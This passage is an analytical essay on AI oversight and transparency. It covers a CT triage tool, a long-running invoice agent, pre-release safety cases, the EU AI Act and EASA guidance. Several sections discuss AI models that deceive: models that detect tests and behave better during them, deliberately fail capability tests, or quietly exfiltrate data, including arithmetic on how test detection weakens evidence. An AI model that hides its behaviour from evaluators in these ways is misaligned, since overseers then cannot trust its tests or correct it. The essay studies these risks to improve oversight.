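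They also argue that oversight often needs several layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, while those in the systemic layer watch many outputs over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows that the template can help planners find gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether overseers who follow such a plan prevent more harm.

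### A decision aid

One example is a tool that examines head CT scans for bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, and a doctor accepts or rejects the finding. Before choosing a treatment, the doctor needs to see the scan with the region marked and know how often the tool is right for similar patients. The doctor also needs a warning if the scan differs from those the developer tested it on.

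The doctor can compare the region the tool marked with the image, and explanations were useful in experiments because they allowed this kind of outside check. An account of the tool's internal calculations would add little.

A missed bleed is harder to catch because the tool marks nothing for the doctor to check. Someone has to read the unflagged scans, or at least a random sample of them. If doctors read every scan as closely as before, the tool saves them little time, though it can still move urgent cases to the front of the queue.

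A single doctor is also unlikely to notice a slow decline in accuracy. Suppose the tool misses 5 percent of bleeds at first and 15 percent after the hospital replaces its scanners. For a doctor who sees ten bleeds a month, expected misses rise from 0.5 to 1.5, an increase the doctor could easily mistake for chance. Across 20 such doctors, they rise from 10 a month to 30. Someone who can suspend the tool needs to see these totals, and the hospital can compile them only if it later learns which patients had bleeds.

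Totals can also reveal that a tool is measuring the wrong thing. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a model that chose patients for extra care by using healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen this. Even a perfect account of how the model predicted costs would not have helped unless someone asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

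### An agent that works for hours

The supervisor of the invoice agent can't follow every step it takes. The supervisor needs to know what the agent is trying to do, which accounts and tools it can use, when it departs from its plan and when it is about to do something irreversible. Monitoring can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to stop < time until harm

OpenAI's new targets allow an hour for handling a serious alert. That could be quick enough for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but an agent can send a bank transfer in seconds. The supervisor has to see the transfer before it happens, and the agent has to wait for approval.

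Requiring a supervisor to approve every action would undermine oversight. If an AI agent takes 200 actions an hour, the supervisor has 18 seconds for each and may soon approve them by habit. If only irreversible actions need approval, and there are four of them, the supervisor can spend three minutes on each, using 12 minutes of the hour.

A company can also set limits before the agent starts. If the agent's account can't send more than £10,000 a day, the company has capped its daily loss from payments without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. Gaube and colleagues think systems of many interacting agents may need limits set in advance, because overseeing them in real time may be infeasible. The volume of messages in the Hugging Face attack supports this view.

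Written reasoning and internal readouts help most when a harmful action looks like a harmless one. An agent might download a full supplier list to look for duplicates or to leak it. Its action log is the same in both cases until it sends the list somewhere.

### A model awaiting release

Before a model's release, the evidence has to reach outside evaluators, any regulators with a legal role, and the managers who will decide whether to release it. It must arrive while they can still change the decision. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

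Engineers in aviation and nuclear power organise such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. Each safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

How far evaluators need to look inside a model depends on what its developer claims. Suppose the developer claims that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. If skilled testers give the model good tools and plenty of time and it still fails, that is strong evidence for the claim, even if nobody knows exactly why it fails, as long as the testers can rule out deliberate failure. If the model can break in and the developer claims only that it won't, tests are weaker evidence, because the model may recognise them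 and behave better than it would in real use.

Tests provide weaker evidence about a model's behaviour in use if the model can detect them. As a rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 1 in 1,000. But if the model would misbehave only when it did not detect a test, and it detects 90 percent of them, only 300 of the tests provide information about its behaviour in use, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it detects every test, the results set no limit on its failure rate in use.

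A reliable readout of whether the model internally classified a test as real use would therefore be valuable, even if the rest of the model remained unexplained. Evaluators would first have to check the readout with the kind of test that several lie detectors failed.

Publishing a model allows outsiders to examine it but doesn't ensure that they are able to. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) distinguish between what a developer releases, what people can do with it, and the effects the developer wanted. In their hypothetical example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority community's dialect under a licence that permits changes. The community may still lack the money or expertise to adapt the model, or not know that it is allowed to.

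A regulator gains little from having a model's weights if it has no staff who can test them. But openness can still have benefits. For example, the researchers who found the flaws in AI lie detectors needed models whose activations they could record.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Three of its articles deal with what people can see:

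- Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to interpret its output. The supplier must provide instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

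None of these articles requires a full explanation of a model's internals. Article 13 requires information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable".

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

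The three articles do not govern the release of general-purpose models. Separate rules require developers of the most capable ones to test them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, goes into more detail about explanations. Its concept paper of March 2024, which it does not yet consider definitive guidance, ties the need for explanation to the AI system's authority:

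| Level | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
| 1B | An assistant that recommends a route | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate with it |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and work towards a shared goal |
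| 3A | Several drones under one person's supervision | Enough to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

Users generally need more explanation as an AI system gains authority, until the system operates without a user. Investigators need records regardless. For Levels 1 and 2, which it covers in detail, the concept paper calls for automatic recording whenever the AI is operating. The record should let investigators reconstruct the AI's inputs and outputs and identify when its cooperation with the user broke down.

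EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can judge from it whether a decision was appropriate. The explanation might include the system's goal, its sources of data and how it traded risks against costs. A crew should know before an AI system lowers the landing gear, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards.

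EASA's guidance suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, and asks designers to take trust into account. This is questionable because trusting users may be the most likely to miss an error, so giving them less detail could increase automation bias. Basing the amount of detail on the risk, the time available and the user's expertise would be safer.

EASA has begun turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 12 to 14. Those articles affect aircraft only through aviation law. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it classifies systems by their authority and then adjusts the requirements according to each system's effect on safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation,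 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The agency says the draft covers Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent, and more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the planned human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposed that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, people need to know less about how a tool works when they can check its results properly.

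### Which demands can be tested

According to Gaube and colleagues, it is difficult to test whether human oversight meets legal requirements. Some of the demands in the AI Act and EASA's guidance suggest an obvious test, but each also leaves something vague:

| Demand | A possible test | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (AI Act) | Stage an incident and reconstruct it from the logs | Which events are relevant to risk |
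| Transparent output (AI Act) | Ask deployers to interpret sample outputs | How much transparency is sufficient |
| Ability to stop the system (AI Act) | Stop it during a drill and time the response | What a safe state is for a half-finished task |
| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Plant errors and count how many the overseer catches | What share the overseer must catch |
| Relevant explanations (EASA) | Compare users' decisions with and without them | How much improvement is enough |
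| Valid explanations (EASA) | Change a factor the explanation names and see whether the output changes | Which tests EASA would accept |

A company can test whether it meets the automation-bias requirement by planting errors in the system's output and counting how many an overseer catches. Completing a training course is weaker evidence, because people who know about the bias can still have it. If an overseer catches 40 out of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 66 and 90 percent. However, 50 planted errors in a week could keep someone more alert than one real error a month would, so a realistic test would use fewer errors and take much longer.

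EASA's requirement for valid explanations is a single sentence, and the concept paper suggests no way to meet it. This may be the hardest requirement for a language model to satisfy, because its written reasoning may not match the process that produced its output.

### How much transparency is enough?

Amodei gives the best argument for requiring an understanding of a model's internals, which is that behaviour alone may not reveal deception. In control theory's terms, testers can't observe the difference between a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only during tests, however many results they collect. This limit matters most when a single failure could do irreversible harm.

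The weakness of this position is that no tool yet has a known detection rate. Requiring full understanding today would prohibit every high-stakes use of large models, including beneficial ones. A looser rule might reward companies for explanations that merely sound convincing.

Others argue that tested behaviour and continued monitoring can be enough. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still don't fully understand how they work, so regulators rely on trials and reports of side effects. Similarly, employers can't inspect a new employee's brain, so they check references, limit the person's authority at first and audit the work.

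A simple formula shows when this approach is reasonable:

expected loss = actions × failure rate × share of failures that monitors miss × loss per failure

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and fails at one in 1,000 produces ten failures a day. If monitors stop 95 percent of them, one gets through every two days on average. If each of those costs the company £200, it loses about £100 a day, which it might accept. The same failure rate would be intolerable if each failure could kill someone.

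Both comparisons have limits. A medicine can't recognise a clinical trial, and its formula doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy. Employees may behave better when someone is watching, but they don't all have the same faults. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of being a thief, the employer should expect about ten thieves. If the company instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 percent chance of being one that would steal, the expected number is the same, but there is a 1 percent chance of 1,000 thieves, which would be harder to survive than ten.

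In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that such policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed algorithms.

An invented example shows how oversight can look better than it is. An AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An overseer corrects 30 of them but also overrides 25 correct decisions. The 55 logged interventions look like vigilance, but they have reduced the number of errors only from 50 to 45.

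In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) described how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. Kroll and colleagues similarly object that post-deployment monitoring and interpretability can push responsibility for safety down to operators and users.

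Transparency can make it easier to blame human overseers unfairly, because a log that shows a clerk clicking "accept" looks like proof of the clerk's fault. A fairer record would also include what the screen displayed, how long the clerk had and how many other cases were waiting. The AI Act requires logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features to name the people who verified a match, so this context could matter in court.

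These criticisms are stronger against relying on an individual overseer than against making the system visible. Green proposes instead that agencies justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both for public review before adoption. This also depends on transparency, but the public would see evidence about the algorithm and its oversight as a whole, instead of an overseer seeing one decision at a time.

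For the CT tool, tests and monitoring are probably enough, provided that doctors check its findings and someone reviews a sample of the scans it doesn't flag. They can also be enough for an agent whose permissions keep its mistakes small and reversible. They are not enough for a model that could do irreversible harm and may recognise its tests, and current internal readouts can't make up for this. The developer would do better to restrict what the model can reach, or to wait. Designers should first settle a question raised by Saghafian and colleagues, which is whether the system needs to be highly autonomous at all.

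### How far the engineering analogy goes

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too novel for traditional safety methods. They point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so a model's test scores are necessary evidence but can't establish that the whole system is safe.

In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that the success of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the two versions of MCAS had important differences. A developer would make the same mistake by using a model's record as a chat assistant to justify giving it access to a bank account.

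Many of the engineering lessons apply directly to the equipment and organisation around a model. A company can compare an agent's command with an independent record of the result, check that its monitor is still running, and ensure that warnings reach someone with authority to stop the work. Because people designed states such as "paused" and "waiting for approval", engineers can also use Degani and Heymann's method to check whether an agent's control panel clearly distinguishes them.

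The method doesn't work on the model itself, because nobody can list its states and what it will do in each. Aircraft engineers specify a system's modes in advance and can use well-understood physics to predict much of its behaviour. But Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

Evaluators also often lack a correct answer to compare with the model's output. Suppose a model disagrees with human reviewers on 20 percent of bids for government contracts. The model might be wrong in all those cases, or the reviewers might be. Lee and colleagues say that developers may then argue only that the system is no worse than the one it replaces, which may never have been certified.

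Models also change faster than aircraft. A company that builds a product on another company's model may receive a new version without notice. If a thorough evaluation takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every four, the results always describe a version that is no longer in use. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update safety cases continually from live measurements. This would help with gradual changes, but live measurements can detect a dangerous new behaviour only after it has begun.

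Engineering offers a precedent for machines that behave differently when they detect a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. But investigators could find Volkswagen's deception in code that people had written, and there may be no such code if a model learns to behave differently during tests.
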